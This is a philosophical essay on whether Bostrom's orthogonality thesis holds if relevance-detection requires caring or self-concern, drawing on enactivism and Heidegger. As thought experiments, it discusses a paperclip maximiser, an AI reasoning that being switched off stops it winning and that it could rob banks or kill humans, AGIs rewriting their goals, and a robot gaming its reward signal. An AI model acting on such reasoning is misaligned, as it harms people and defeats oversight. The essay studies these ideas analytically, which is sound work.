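# If relevance requires caring, can high intelligence still go with any goal?

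## The two claims and how they could conflict

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on what that mind could want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and much of the worry about advanced AI depends on it. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a very capable machine to want anything that humans would recognise as worthwhile.

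The other claim, held by enactivists and by philosophers influenced by Martin Heidegger, is that a mind can tell what is relevant in a situation only if things matter to it. Enactivists treat thinking as something living bodies do in dealing with their surroundings, and many of them also trace this mattering to the organism's need to keep itself alive.

The two claims seem to conflict. Bostrom allows for a brilliant mind that cares only about paperclips, but on the enactive view it is hard to see how such a mind could work out what to pay attention to. Whether the claims really conflict depends on the exact wording of Bostrom's thesis and on some steps in the enactive argument that are easy to overlook.

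### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal, as a person might save money to buy a house. Each point on the graph stands for a possible agent, and the thesis is that possible agents fill nearly all of it, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

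His examples are deliberately silly, to break the habit of reading human motives into machines. One AI's only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, another calculates digits of pi forever, and a third, the paperclip maximiser, wants as many paperclips as possible. Human minds are very similar to one another compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring because it evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

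Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This instrumental sense is deliberately narrow. An agent could be highly intelligent in this sense and still lack whatever else philosophers require of a fully rational being, such as a grasp of moral facts. Bostrom chooses this definition because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without having any good sense.

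The thesis comes with caveats, and pointing one of them out does not refute it. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complex motivations. An agent may not count as having a goal unless the goal is connected to how the agent makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about logical possibility, and Bostrom warns in a footnote that it does not follow that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal they liked, even if they knew how to build the intelligence.

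The limits on memory and processing restrict which complex goals a weak mind can have. For capable minds, the only goal ruled out on his list is the wish to be stupid. His remark about decision-making matters more here, because in it he concedes that a goal belongs to an agent only if the agent is organised in the right way. The enactive argument can be read as a much more demanding account of that organisation.

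Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two readings of the claim that goals and intelligence "can freely vary". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a formal statement of everything an agent cares about.) The strong thesis is that in every environment, more or less any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible. The weak thesis is that for more or less any pairing, there is some environment in which it is possible.

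The difference matters because other agents can put an AGI at a disadvantage for keeping a goal. Suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward if she treats it nicely. Once she has done so, the AGI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she treats it badly. The AGI would do better, even by its original goals, if it visibly rewrote them so that it disliked breaking promises. Miller and colleagues think that an AGI far more powerful than everyone around it would face no such pressure, that one with a few strong rivals would make some changes, and that one among many ruthless equals would give up nearly all of its original goals to survive. Since the result depends on the other agents around the AGI, it counts against the strong thesis but not the weak one.

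An argument from relevance, if it worked, would count against the weak thesis too. It concerns what a mind must be like to be generally intelligent in any environment, so moving the mind to a friendlier one would not make it possible to pair high intelligence with just any goal.

### Relevance, concern and self-maintenance

The frame problem began as a technical puzzle in logic-based AI. A programmer who writes down that painting an object changes its colour also has to write down that moving it does not, and so on for almost every pairing of an action with a property. Logicians have more or less solved that puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Philosophers use the name for a wider problem, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines as explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in context.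 When a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard, the cup's new position matters if the robot is making tea, because a pot can now fill it, while the newly bare patch of shelf matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard. Listing what is relevant in each context does not help much, because the robot must first recognise which context it is in, and to do that it must already know which features to look at. Hubert Dreyfus, who used Heidegger's ideas to criticise classical AI, called this a regress of contexts.

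A concern is a lasting stake in how things turn out, so that the outcome matters to the agent itself. This is different from having a task. A thermostat switches the heating on at 18 degrees, but it has nothing at stake if the room stays cold. Self-concern is concern for one's own continued existence. One disputed question is whether a goal that a programmer writes into a machine could ever count as the machine's own concern. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is firmly sceptical, objecting that in present systems the standards of success come from outside and act as fixed conditions for the system to meet.

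The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela call what a living cell does autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. The cell's chemistry makes its membrane and proteins, which keep the chemistry going. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* describes such a system as having operational closure, meaning that other processes inside the system enable each of its processes. Sunlight and food still come from outside. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than itself.

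A system is precarious if it will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. Unlike a stone, a bacterium falls apart if it stops working. Needing a supply from outside is not enough to make a system precarious. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a river also depends on a constant flow, but it takes no steps to find more water in a drought, while a thirsty animal will walk a long way to a water hole.

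Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for an organism's grasp of its surroundings as good or bad for it, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the austere use, it only names the way a living system regulates itself and its interactions with the environment. Other writers hold that this regulation brings with it a perspective, care, concern, value and meaning. The step from self-regulation to caring is contentious, and a good part of the case against orthogonality depends on it.

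### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. General intelligence, which is competence across open-ended situations that nobody has specified in advance, requires the ability to pick out what is relevant in such situations.
2. Only an agent with concerns of its own can do that.
3. Concern is at bottom self-concern.
4. Self-concern limits the final goals an agent can have.

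If all four hold, general intelligence cannot go with just any final goal. The first three come mainly from *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to argue against the idea that thinking is computation. It is Heylighen who explicitly applies relevance and the frame problem to Bostrom's thesis. He defines values as systematic preferences and describes them as "relevance filters", which select the few aspects of an overwhelming world that deserve attention. If that is right, an agent's values are part of its intelligence, and replacing them would change that intelligence.

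The argument for the first premise depends on Jaeger and colleagues' distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a board game, somebody has already defined the objects and the allowed moves. In a large world, an agent must turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem before it can reason about it.

Heylighen points out that a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences to consider. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no physical device could check them all. An intelligent agent therefore has to be selective, but this gives us little reason to think it has to care, because chess programs beat the best human players with only a search procedure and a way of scoring positions. If intelligence needs something that only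 caring can supply, that need must come from the open-endedness of the real world, not from the number of possibilities.

A defender of orthogonality could reply that the thesis was only ever about instrumental intelligence, but this reply is weaker than it looks. The agents Bostrom worries about predict and plan in the actual world, and it is hard to see how they could do that without being generally intelligent. The first premise applies to instrumental intelligence unless the term means only skill in closed domains, in which case the thesis is safe but of little interest.

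The two senses of intelligence also appear in a separate dispute over whether a really intelligent agent would question its own goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) grants that superintelligent agents could reflect on their final goals, but holds that they would rarely or never change them outside certain game-theoretic situations. The relevance argument is about how an agent becomes capable of such reflection in the first place.

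Jaeger and colleagues support the second premise by arguing that if you want nothing, and nothing in your world is good or bad, you cannot realise what is relevant for you. This argument depends heavily on the words "for you". It is close to a truism that nothing is relevant *for* a being with no stake in anything. Whether such a being could reliably pick out what is relevant to a task, or to somebody else, is an open question. If it could, recognising relevance would be a skill like any other, learnable from examples, and the orthogonality thesis would be unaffected.

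The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but this doesn't explain how anything could work out that bananas and mandolins were what mattered. Heylighen, the most explicit critic of orthogonality, accepts that relevance needs values but does not insist that they be the agent's own. He thinks that language models avoid the frame problem with values they have absorbed from human writing, and he denies that they have any drive of their own. He therefore does not follow the four-premise argument as far as self-concern.

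The next step is from concern in general to self-concern. Jaeger and colleagues hold that true internal motivation can arise only from precariousness, and that a motive imposed from outside can at best mimic it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* makes a matching claim about perception, that what an agent perceives is what is relevant to its self-maintenance.

"At bottom" could mean that concern came from self-concern in the course of evolution. On Heylighen's account, natural selection removed the organisms that failed to keep themselves going and left the survivors with internal stand-ins for selection, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. "At bottom" could also mean that concern consists in self-concern, so that nothing could have one without the other. The argument depends on this second reading, because a machine has a different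 history, and knowing where animal values came from is not enough to establish what a machine must have.

Two papers object at this point. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) agrees that intelligence needs motivation but denies that it needs a living body. On this view, all the intelligent agents we know of are organisms because staying alive is hard enough to require intelligence, but other hard tasks with real-world stakes would do as well. The critique *Living systems* accepts that organisms and their environments affect each other, but argues that this does not justify the language of purpose that enactivists use to describe it. If either is right, an intelligent mind might still have to care about something, but orthogonality would survive because nothing so far specifies what that mind must care about.

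Someone could accept all of this and still deny that self-concern limits final goals. A person's body goes on regulating its temperature and repairing its tissues even while the person refuses food for a political cause. Perhaps self-maintenance is part of the mechanism that makes relevance possible, but need not be among the things the agent pursues for their own sake. In that case the first three premises are true, but they rule out no combination of intelligence and final goal on Bostrom's graph. The fourth premise, that self-concern limits final goals, has had the least direct defence, even though the rest of the argument has no bearing on orthogonality without it.

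### Exclusion, addition and tendency

The fourth premise is also vague, because "limits" could mean at least three things that differ greatly in strength. Here *G* stands for the full set of an agent's final goals and *s* for its own survival.

- **Exclusion:** some final goals are impossible for capable minds. There is a goal *g* that no highly capable agent has in its *G*. An example would be a superintelligence whose final goal is its own immediate destruction, if no such thing could exist.
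- **Addition:** every capable mind has one extra final goal. *G* always contains *s*, and the rest of *G* can be anything. A paperclip maker could exist, but only one that also values its own survival for its own sake.
- **Tendency:** every *G* remains possible, and some are less likely than others. Capable minds that care only about the digits of pi might turn up less often than capable minds that care about company, without being impossible.

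An argument that excludes some goals contradicts Bostrom's wording only if it excludes many. His "more or less" allows for odd exceptions such as the wish to be stupid, and the wish to vanish at once seems to be another. To refute him, a critic would have to rule out a large share of goals, for instance every goal that has no bearing on the agent's own survival. The premises as they stand don't justify this, since they imply that an agent must care about itself but not that it can care about nothing else.

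Addition refutes the thesis if the thesis is about complete sets of goals, but not if it is about goals taken one at a time. It makes every *G* without *s* impossible, including that of the sand-counter, whose *sole* fundamental goal was supposed to be counting. It also contradicts a remark elsewhere in Bostrom's paper that some artificial agents may place no final value on their own survival. But his official statement of the thesis uses the phrase "any final goal", in the singular, and for any *g* there is still a possible agent that has *g* together with *s*. Addition may change little in practice, because most agents with goals about the future would have reason to protect themselves anyway, as a means to those goals.

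The orthogonality thesis could be true even if high intelligence tends to go with certain goals. "Orthogonal" may sound like "uncorrelated", but the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are common, and Bostrom himself expects AIs with simple goals to be easier to build than AIs with human-like values. Some objections to the thesis support only a tendency. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites research on embodied cognition in which human intelligence looks like a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of selfhood, and concludes that it is not at all clear that these can be separated. That is a good reason to doubt that separating them will be easy, but it is evidence about one kind of mind, and the thesis covers all possible minds.

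### Eight minds that test the argument

Philosophers and AI researchers on both sides have appealed to eight kinds of mind, some real and some imagined. Each kind tests a different part of the argument.

| Mind | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| A bacterium swimming towards sugar | Whether self-maintenance is enough to make anything relevant, and whether "concern" is the right word for what a bacterium has |
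| A superintelligence that understands morality and ignores it | Whether the argument from relevance differs from the older objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see which goals are worth having and adopt them |
| The paperclip maximiser | Whether a single arbitrary goal can do the work of a concern |
| A paperclip maker that also values its own survival | Whether addition would make any difference to what such an agent does |
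| Human beings | How far final goals can vary among minds that share the same bodily needs |
| The bodhisattva, the figure in Buddhism who works to free all beings from suffering | Whether greater intelligence brings wider care, a limit on goals that self-concern alone would not explain |
| Machines built to keep themselves within limits | Whether engineers can produce self-concern, or only an imitation of it |
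| Language models | Whether broad competence is possible without a body to maintain or a stake in the outcome |

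## A bacterium swimming towards sugar: how self-maintenance is said to create relevance

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, finds food without being able to steer. It swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, called a run. Then the spinning filaments that drive it separate, and it tumbles on the spot before setting off again in a roughly random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away from it. Over many runs it drifts towards the sugar without any part of it determining where the sugar is.

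Enactivists often use this example because a bacterium is about the simplest thing that seems to have something at stake. The philosopher Evan Thompson, following Varela, begins by noting that what a bacterium senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses. In a passage that Villalobos and Ward quote in *Living systems*, he then claims that sucrose would exist without bacteria but is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. The bacterium's surroundings therefore have what Thompson calls a "surplus of significance" over their chemistry.

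A relation of this kind can differ between organisms without being a matter of opinion. Jaeger and colleagues compare a paramecium, a single-celled creature that has to drill through water as if through syrup, with a porpoise, for which the same water is thin and fluid.

So far the claim is hard to deny, but it does not establish much. Petrol is also a real liquid that counts as fuel only for certain engines, and nobody infers that those engines care about it. Enactivists have to explain what the bacterium has that the engine lacks.

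### Need, and doing something about it

Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, begin their answer with an idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas. An organism lasts only by replacing the matter it is made of. It has a kind of freedom because it does not depend on any particular atoms, but Jonas called this freedom "needful" because the organism always needs new matter. Unlike an engine, which is still an engine when its tank is empty, a bacterium stops being a bacterium if it goes without food for long enough.

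Jonas also held that every living thing has an inner life. He reasoned that we know our own first-hand and that evolution connects us with everything else alive. Di Paolo and colleagues admit that science has no tools for demonstrating such an inner life, and that argument alone will not convince readers who can't see concern in their own case. Evolutionary continuity doesn't establish it either, because a trait can be present at one end of a gradual series and absent at the other. A gradual path presumably also connects living things with the lifeless chemistry they came from, and few people would conclude that the chemistry had an inner life.

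In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that a cell that merely produces itself can survive a good deal of disturbance without registering that anything is going wrong. He called the missing capacity adaptivity, and Kiverstein and colleagues quote his definition in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). In simplified form, let *d* be the distance between the organism's present state and the nearest state in which it could no longer keep itself going. Bare self-production requires only that *d* stay above zero. An adaptive system also responds to the direction in which *d* is changing. When *d* is small and shrinking, the system acts to halt or reverse the change before *d* reaches zero.

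Self-production alone accounts only for the difference between being alive and being dead, while adaptivity also accounts for doing better or worse while alive. Di Paolo and colleagues contrast two forms of adaptivity. A sulphur bacterium survives without oxygen in marine sediment by changing its own internal organisation, while another bacterium swims up a sugar gradient and so changes its relation to its surroundings. They count only the swimmer as a minimal agent. On the enactivists' account, then, self-maintenance creates relevance only in an organism that also regulates how well its self-maintenance is going.

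### The candle flame objection

Villalobos and Ward doubt that any of this produces purposes or norms. In *Living systems*, they criticise Thompson's passage about sucrose, which relies on the bacterium's closed loop of sensing and moving, and on its selective interaction with its surroundings. They argue that neither is enough. A closed loop, unlike an arrow, doesn't point anywhere. The sugar and the bacterium's movement are both links in the loop, and only an observer singles out the sugar as what the whole loop is aimed at. Maturana himself drew much the same conclusion, and held that a living system operating as a closed system cannot distinguish inside from outside.

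A candle flame also interacts selectively with its surroundings. Oxygen keeps it burning and argon makes no difference to it, but we do not say that the flame seeks or values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward accept that the loop and the selectivity together might be enough for something to have a purpose, but they think enactivists need to explain why.

Enactivists have two replies. Jaeger and colleagues point out that, unlike cells, flames and hurricanes do not make their own parts. A flame is also not adaptive, because it does nothing to get more oxygen when oxygen runs short. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but set it aside, so their argument is most effective against accounts based on self-production alone.

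These replies explain how a bacterium differs from a flame, but not why the difference should make anything good or bad. The definition of adaptivity in terms of *d* refers only to distances and directions, so a critic could accept all of it as a description of a mechanism.

The dispute may be partly about how much "good" implies. Gardeners say that water is good for a tomato plant without supposing that the plant minds going dry. Sugar is good for a bacterium in at least this weak sense, which is enough to say that the bacterium needs sugar but not that it is concerned about it, if concern means that the outcome matters to the agent itself. Jaeger and colleagues say that the bacterium intends nothing and is not aware of what it is doing. "Need" seems a better word than "concern" for what a bacterium has.

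### Could a bacterium value poison?

Di Paolo and colleagues use a thought experiment to reject a simpler theory, that evolution built a few values into the bacterium, such as "sugar is good", and that its behaviour follows from them. If a piece of genetic code made food good for an organism, they argue, then a mutation in that code could make poison good for it even while the poison was killing it, which they find absurd. On their view, a mutation could make poison good only by changing the whole organism so that it thrived on the substance, which would then no longer be poison. They compare this to a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until his metabolism depends on it. The drug's value for him reverses only because his body has changed.

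A mutant bacterium that swam skilfully towards poison would combine ordinary competence with a bizarre goal, which is the kind of combination Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. Di Paolo and colleagues deny that poison could be *good for* the mutant, but it doesn't follow that no mutant could *pursue* poison, and Bostrom's thesis is about what agents pursue. A change to its receptors could presumably make a bacterium swim towards something toxic as competently as before. Natural selection would probably soon eliminate the mutant's descendants, but the makers of a machine could keep it running whatever it pursued.

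Even without a mutation, a bacterium can approach something it doesn't need. Di Paolo and colleagues mention a bacterium swimming up a gradient of saccharin as it would up one of sugar. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, but it fits the way receptors work, because a receptor responds to the molecules that bind to it whether or not the cell can live on them.

An enactivist can reasonably reply that the saccharine case supports their view, since swimming towards saccharine is a mistake only because the bacterium needs sugar. That seems right as an account of why we call it a mistake. But an enactivist who says this also concedes that the receptor, rather than the need, directs the swimming from moment to moment. The need helps explain why bacteria have such receptors.

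Di Paolo and colleagues have some experimental evidence that values are harder to detach from behaviour than this suggests. In a computer simulation, an evolutionary algorithm shaped the neural network of a two-wheeled robot so that it would approach lights and also produce a signal showing how well the approach was going. The signal was surprisingly accurate, even though activity in the left light sensor raised it and activity in the right one lowered it. This tracked progress only because of the particular path the robot always took towards a light.

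The researchers then let the robot's connections change to make the signal as strong as possible. Its behaviour quickly got worse, and it ended up moving in a large circle, avoiding the light. The signal had indicated success only under the old behaviour, and what it indicated changed as the behaviour changed.

The robot experiment is a good reason not to picture a mind as a planner with a removable goal module, but it is weaker evidence against orthogonality. The robot's new behaviour served the signal rather than the light, which shows that the designers could not give it the goal they intended by separating value from behaviour in this way. Bostrom already warns that giving a system the goal you want may be hard, and the experiment does not show that some goal was impossible for the robot.

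### Large worlds and small ones

Nothing so far connects the need for sugar with intelligence. Jaeger and colleagues try to connect the two with roughly the following argument.

1. An organism's surroundings contain indefinitely many features that might matter to it. The features that do matter have no property in common, so nobody could list them in advance.
2. A formal problem needs a starting state, a goal state and a set of permitted moves, and the world does not come divided up in this way.
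3. Rules of thumb make problems easier, but to choose the right rule an agent must already have recognised what kind of situation it is in.
4. Treating that recognition as another formal problem leads to a regress like the one Dreyfus described, because the new problem needs a starting state, a goal and permitted moves of its own.
5. So no formal procedure can completely capture the ability to pick out what is relevant.
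6. Organisms have this ability, so they must get it from somewhere else. They get it from their self-maintaining organisation, which gives them goals of their own.

The authors compare the fifth step to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, according to which any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unprovable. They claim that a computer will never capture the whole ability, even if it can imitate parts of it.

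The bacterium's basic goal is to go on producing itself. When it responds to sugar, it expects, in a very thin sense, to find something useful further up the gradient. Its surroundings offer opportunities and obstacles, which psychologists call affordances, and these depend on what the bacterium needs and can do. Its goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another as it moves. If a nutrient and a toxin lie in the same direction, it has reason both to approach and to keep away. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the motive for all of this comes from the bacterium's precarious existence.

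Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that nothing is intrinsically relevant to an algorithm. An algorithm's small world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on, and someone else has already decided what counts as success there. The algorithm also does nothing to stay in existence. A user can store it, erase it and load it again, and it will work just as well as before.

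The bacterium is an awkward example for this argument. Jaeger and colleagues describe its responses as evolved habits with very little flexibility, and say it can tell food from poison because of trial and error over countless generations. An individual bacterium therefore does very little to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem. Natural selection determined which chemicals it would respond to before it existed, much as a programmer determines what an algorithm will respond to. Jaeger would answer that a cell builds its own receptors, whereas somebody else has to supply an algorithm's sensors and rules. This is a real difference, but it concerns whom things are relevant to, not how well the bacterium copes with situations its ancestors never met.

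*E. coli* has as much at stake as any living thing but almost no general intelligence. So it could at most show that having a stake makes some things relevant, not that competence in open-ended situations depends on having one.

Swimming towards sugar does not seem to depend on self-maintenance. *The Problem of Meaning* describes a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues in which an artificial agent learned to follow a chemical gradient as bacteria do, although it had no metabolism to maintain. Jaeger would call this mimicry in a small world. He would have a point, because Kiverstein and colleagues admit that the designers of most such models specify the available options in advance. But if mimicry gets results, it counts as intelligence in Bostrom's instrumental sense. Mimicry might still fail as the world gets larger and less predictable, but a bacterium is too limited to show whether it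 would.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that no algorithm could be generally intelligent. The orthogonality thesis covers every kind of possible mind, including living ones. Jaeger himself predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come from a biological laboratory, and we would still want to know what such a creature could care about.

On this account, its primary goal would be to stay alive, and its other goals could vary widely. Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms acquire new goals as they act, and that nobody can specify in advance which goals evolution will produce. They would probably object to Bostrom's graph because it lays out every possible goal beforehand. But that objection gives no reason to think that large parts of the graph are empty.

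At most, this gives us addition, in which every capable mind also values its own survival. Even that may be too strong. In a footnote, Jaeger allows for exceptions to the rule that organisms try to stay alive. He explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, but accepts that human suicide does not fit this pattern, and says only that overcoming the survival instinct takes considerable effort. A drive that a mind can overcome looks more like a tendency than a final goal that every capable mind must have.

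### Norms that come from habits

Some enactivists go much further. As Di Paolo and colleagues read him, Andreas Weber seems to imply that everything of value to an organism ultimately gets that value from what it does for the organism's metabolism. If this were true of every capable mind, Bostrom would be wrong that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A mind could make paperclips or count sand only as a way of staying alive, not as a final goal.

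But Di Paolo and colleagues reject this view for complex organisms. The mechanisms of addiction may involve metabolism, but smoking is not about survival as breathing is. When somebody takes an overdose of sleeping pills, the body keeps working to stay alive even though the person is trying to die. So prominent enactivists do not accept the version of the theory that would exclude the most goals.

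They instead propose defining the value of a situation more broadly, as the extent to which it affects the viability of a process that sustains itself, is precarious and generates an identity. Metabolism is one such process, and there may be others. They leave open whether genuine values could exist without any autopoiesis.

Habits are the most developed alternative. *The Problem of Meaning* gives the example of smoking a cigarette first thing in the morning. The habit depends on nerves, muscles and surroundings that regular smoking has shaped, and it will die out if the smoker stops for long enough. It is therefore self-sustaining and precarious. A situation can be good for the habit because it helps keep the habit going, even if it harms the smoker's lungs.

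Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. They say that a single habit resembles "more a parasite than a proper subject", and that a self appears only when many habits depend on one another, so that each can help or harm the whole network. A goal is then a temporary way of organising behaviour within the network, and an error is a failure to coordinate goals and actions.

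Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that Piaget described in infants. A baby who has found a toy at place A several times watches somebody hide it at place B, then reaches for A again. The baby's survival doesn't depend on getting this right. They count behaviour as goal-directed if it begins in relation to a goal, adjusts when something interferes, and ends in a way that makes sense, whether the agent recognises success or gives up. The baby's behaviour meets these conditions even though it fails.

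This fits human life much better than metabolism does, but the candle flame objection also applies here. A riverbed sustains itself too, and we don't think a river makes a mistake when it floods. Barandiaran and Rama would say the difference is in how the habits depend on one another. They may be right, but a critic can again ask why more complicated dependence should amount to caring.

If habits can be the basis of concern, an agent could have a very wide range of final goals. Its concern would depend on how its habits fit together, and almost any goal could organise a network of habits, including a goal that damages the body the network depends on. The theory might exclude a mind with one isolated drive and no other habits, or a goal whose pursuit would immediately destroy the network, but it would not exclude a goal for being pointless or repugnant.

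Self-concern also becomes a much weaker constraint on an agent's goals. If an agent consists partly of its ways of acting, then caring about its own continuation largely means caring about continuing to act in those ways. An agent that organised everything it did around counting sand would, in this sense, look after itself by counting more sand.

### A stake in a way of life

Heidegger's account of concern starts with people, not cells. He thought that a human being's own existence is an issue for it. By this he mainly meant that people live as carpenters, parents or teachers and can succeed or fail in these roles, not that they try to stay alive. The weight of a hammer matters to a carpenter because of the joint she is making, the joint matters because of the table, and the table matters because she is a carpenter. The explanation ends with a way of living rather than a need for food or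 warmth.

Dreyfus argued that someone already involved in such a life doesn't have to search a list of facts for the relevant ones. John Haugeland, another American philosopher influenced by Heidegger, complained that the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn. He thought that understanding something involves caring whether you have got it right.

Enactivism inherited some of these ideas through Jonas, as Villalobos and Ward note, but it applies to every organism what Heidegger had said about human existence. If we go back to Heidegger's version, the bacterium is no longer a simple example of what he described, because it can die but has no idea of what kind of bacterium to be and so cannot fail to become it. The premise that concern is at bottom self-concern also changes its meaning, because the self is now the person someone is trying to be and not the body that keeps them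 alive.

There is some reason to think this kind of concern helps with competence. Drawing on Dreyfus's work on how people acquire skills, Di Paolo and colleagues note that experience changes along with performance as a beginner becomes an expert. An apprentice who cares about a botched joint will probably come to notice what makes joints go wrong. But it is unclear how much of this depends on caring, because the apprentice also gets corrected. With enough correction, a learner might come to notice the same things without caring about joints at all. A Heideggerian who wants to limit orthogonality has to show that correction would not be enough.

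Even if caring is necessary, ways of life differ so much that the account leaves most final goals open, including goals that shorten the agent's life. It requires only that the agent can fail at what it is doing and that failure matters to it. Ways of life are usually shared, which might set a stricter limit. Nobody can be a carpenter without a practice of carpentry, and if every final goal also needed a shared practice, a solitary mind that counted sand for its own sake might be impossible. But people have built shared ways of life around very odd and very cruel pursuits. The requirement would exclude certain solitary minds but still allow a community that counted sand.

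## A superintelligence that understands morality and ignores it: two kinds of objection

Suppose that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every subject, has mastered moral philosophy. It writes better ethics papers than any professor and gives people good advice about their obligations. When asked, it agrees that turning everybody into paperclips is wrong and explains why, but it continues to do it.

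Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could understand morality and ignore it, and there are two very different reasons to doubt this. According to the rationalist objection, a sufficiently intelligent mind would see which goals are worth having and adopt them. According to the constitutive objection, no mind could become that intelligent without certain concerns, which may have nothing to do with morality. Most replies from philosophers address the rationalist objection, and few of these help much against the constitutive one.

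### Why would it never question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on one reading. They object to an argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, which combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They say the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape human control, an AI would need the general intelligence that people have, only more of it, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds only for intelligence in the instrumental sense.

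To repair the argument, a defender could claim that generally intelligent agents can have any goal too. Müller and Cannon doubt this, because general intelligence seems to include the ability to reflect on goals. Someone whose parents raised them to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. Müller and Cannon consider four things that a defender might say about intelligent agents:

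1. They are unable to reflect on their goals.
2. They are able to reflect on their goals, but would not do so.
3. They would reflect on their goals, but never revise them.
4. They would revise their goals, but not act on the revised ones.

They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. This argument is weak as it stands. It shows that general intelligence can go with changing one's goals, but the orthogonality thesis only requires that some generally intelligent agents would not change theirs.

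Müller and Cannon have a better argument, about a hugely improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to conclude that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. An ordinary Go program never considers anything beyond the board. A machine that thinks of robbing a bank has recognised that something outside the game can be relevant, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would recognise the relevance of banks but never consider whether Go is worth winning.

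The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström answers them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He also agrees that it would act on any revised goals, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve. He considers it an open question how often it would reflect on its final goals, and thinks the answer might depend on its design.

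His disagreement is mainly about whether an AI would revise its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips. Häggström's exception is a more powerful AI that threatens to smash the maximiser, but promises to look after a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it switches. The maximiser would then switch for the sake of the paperclips.

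The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't find a more fundamental standard than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until something worthier turned up. He admits that this reply is slightly circular. It assumes that a superintelligent mind could have making paperclips as a stable final goal, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

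His answer about the Go machine is more persuasive. Calling a thought accessible to a machine can mean that the machine can consider it or that the machine can conclude it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can. But greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means better for winning at Go, it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and the machine would be right to reject the claim. If "better" means something independent of the machine's goals, such as causing less suffering, the machine may well agree that keeping promises is better and still continue playing Go.

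Dung (2024) makes the same point more generally in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final goals, and moral reasoning is part of intelligence. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still have no motive to do it.

People seem to change their final goals after thinking about them, which is an obvious difficulty for the thesis. Dung suggests that the real final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, because people on hunger strike seem to put something else ahead of food. His other suggestion, that humans and AI systems might differ in this respect, is safer. The thesis covers all possible minds, so it could be true even if every human gave up bad goals after enough reflection.

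### Could moral learning be hard to leave out?

Müller and Cannon imagine a mind that already has general intelligence and then reasons its way to better goals. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, considers whether sensitivity to the moral features of a situation might develop along with general intelligence, so that engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other.

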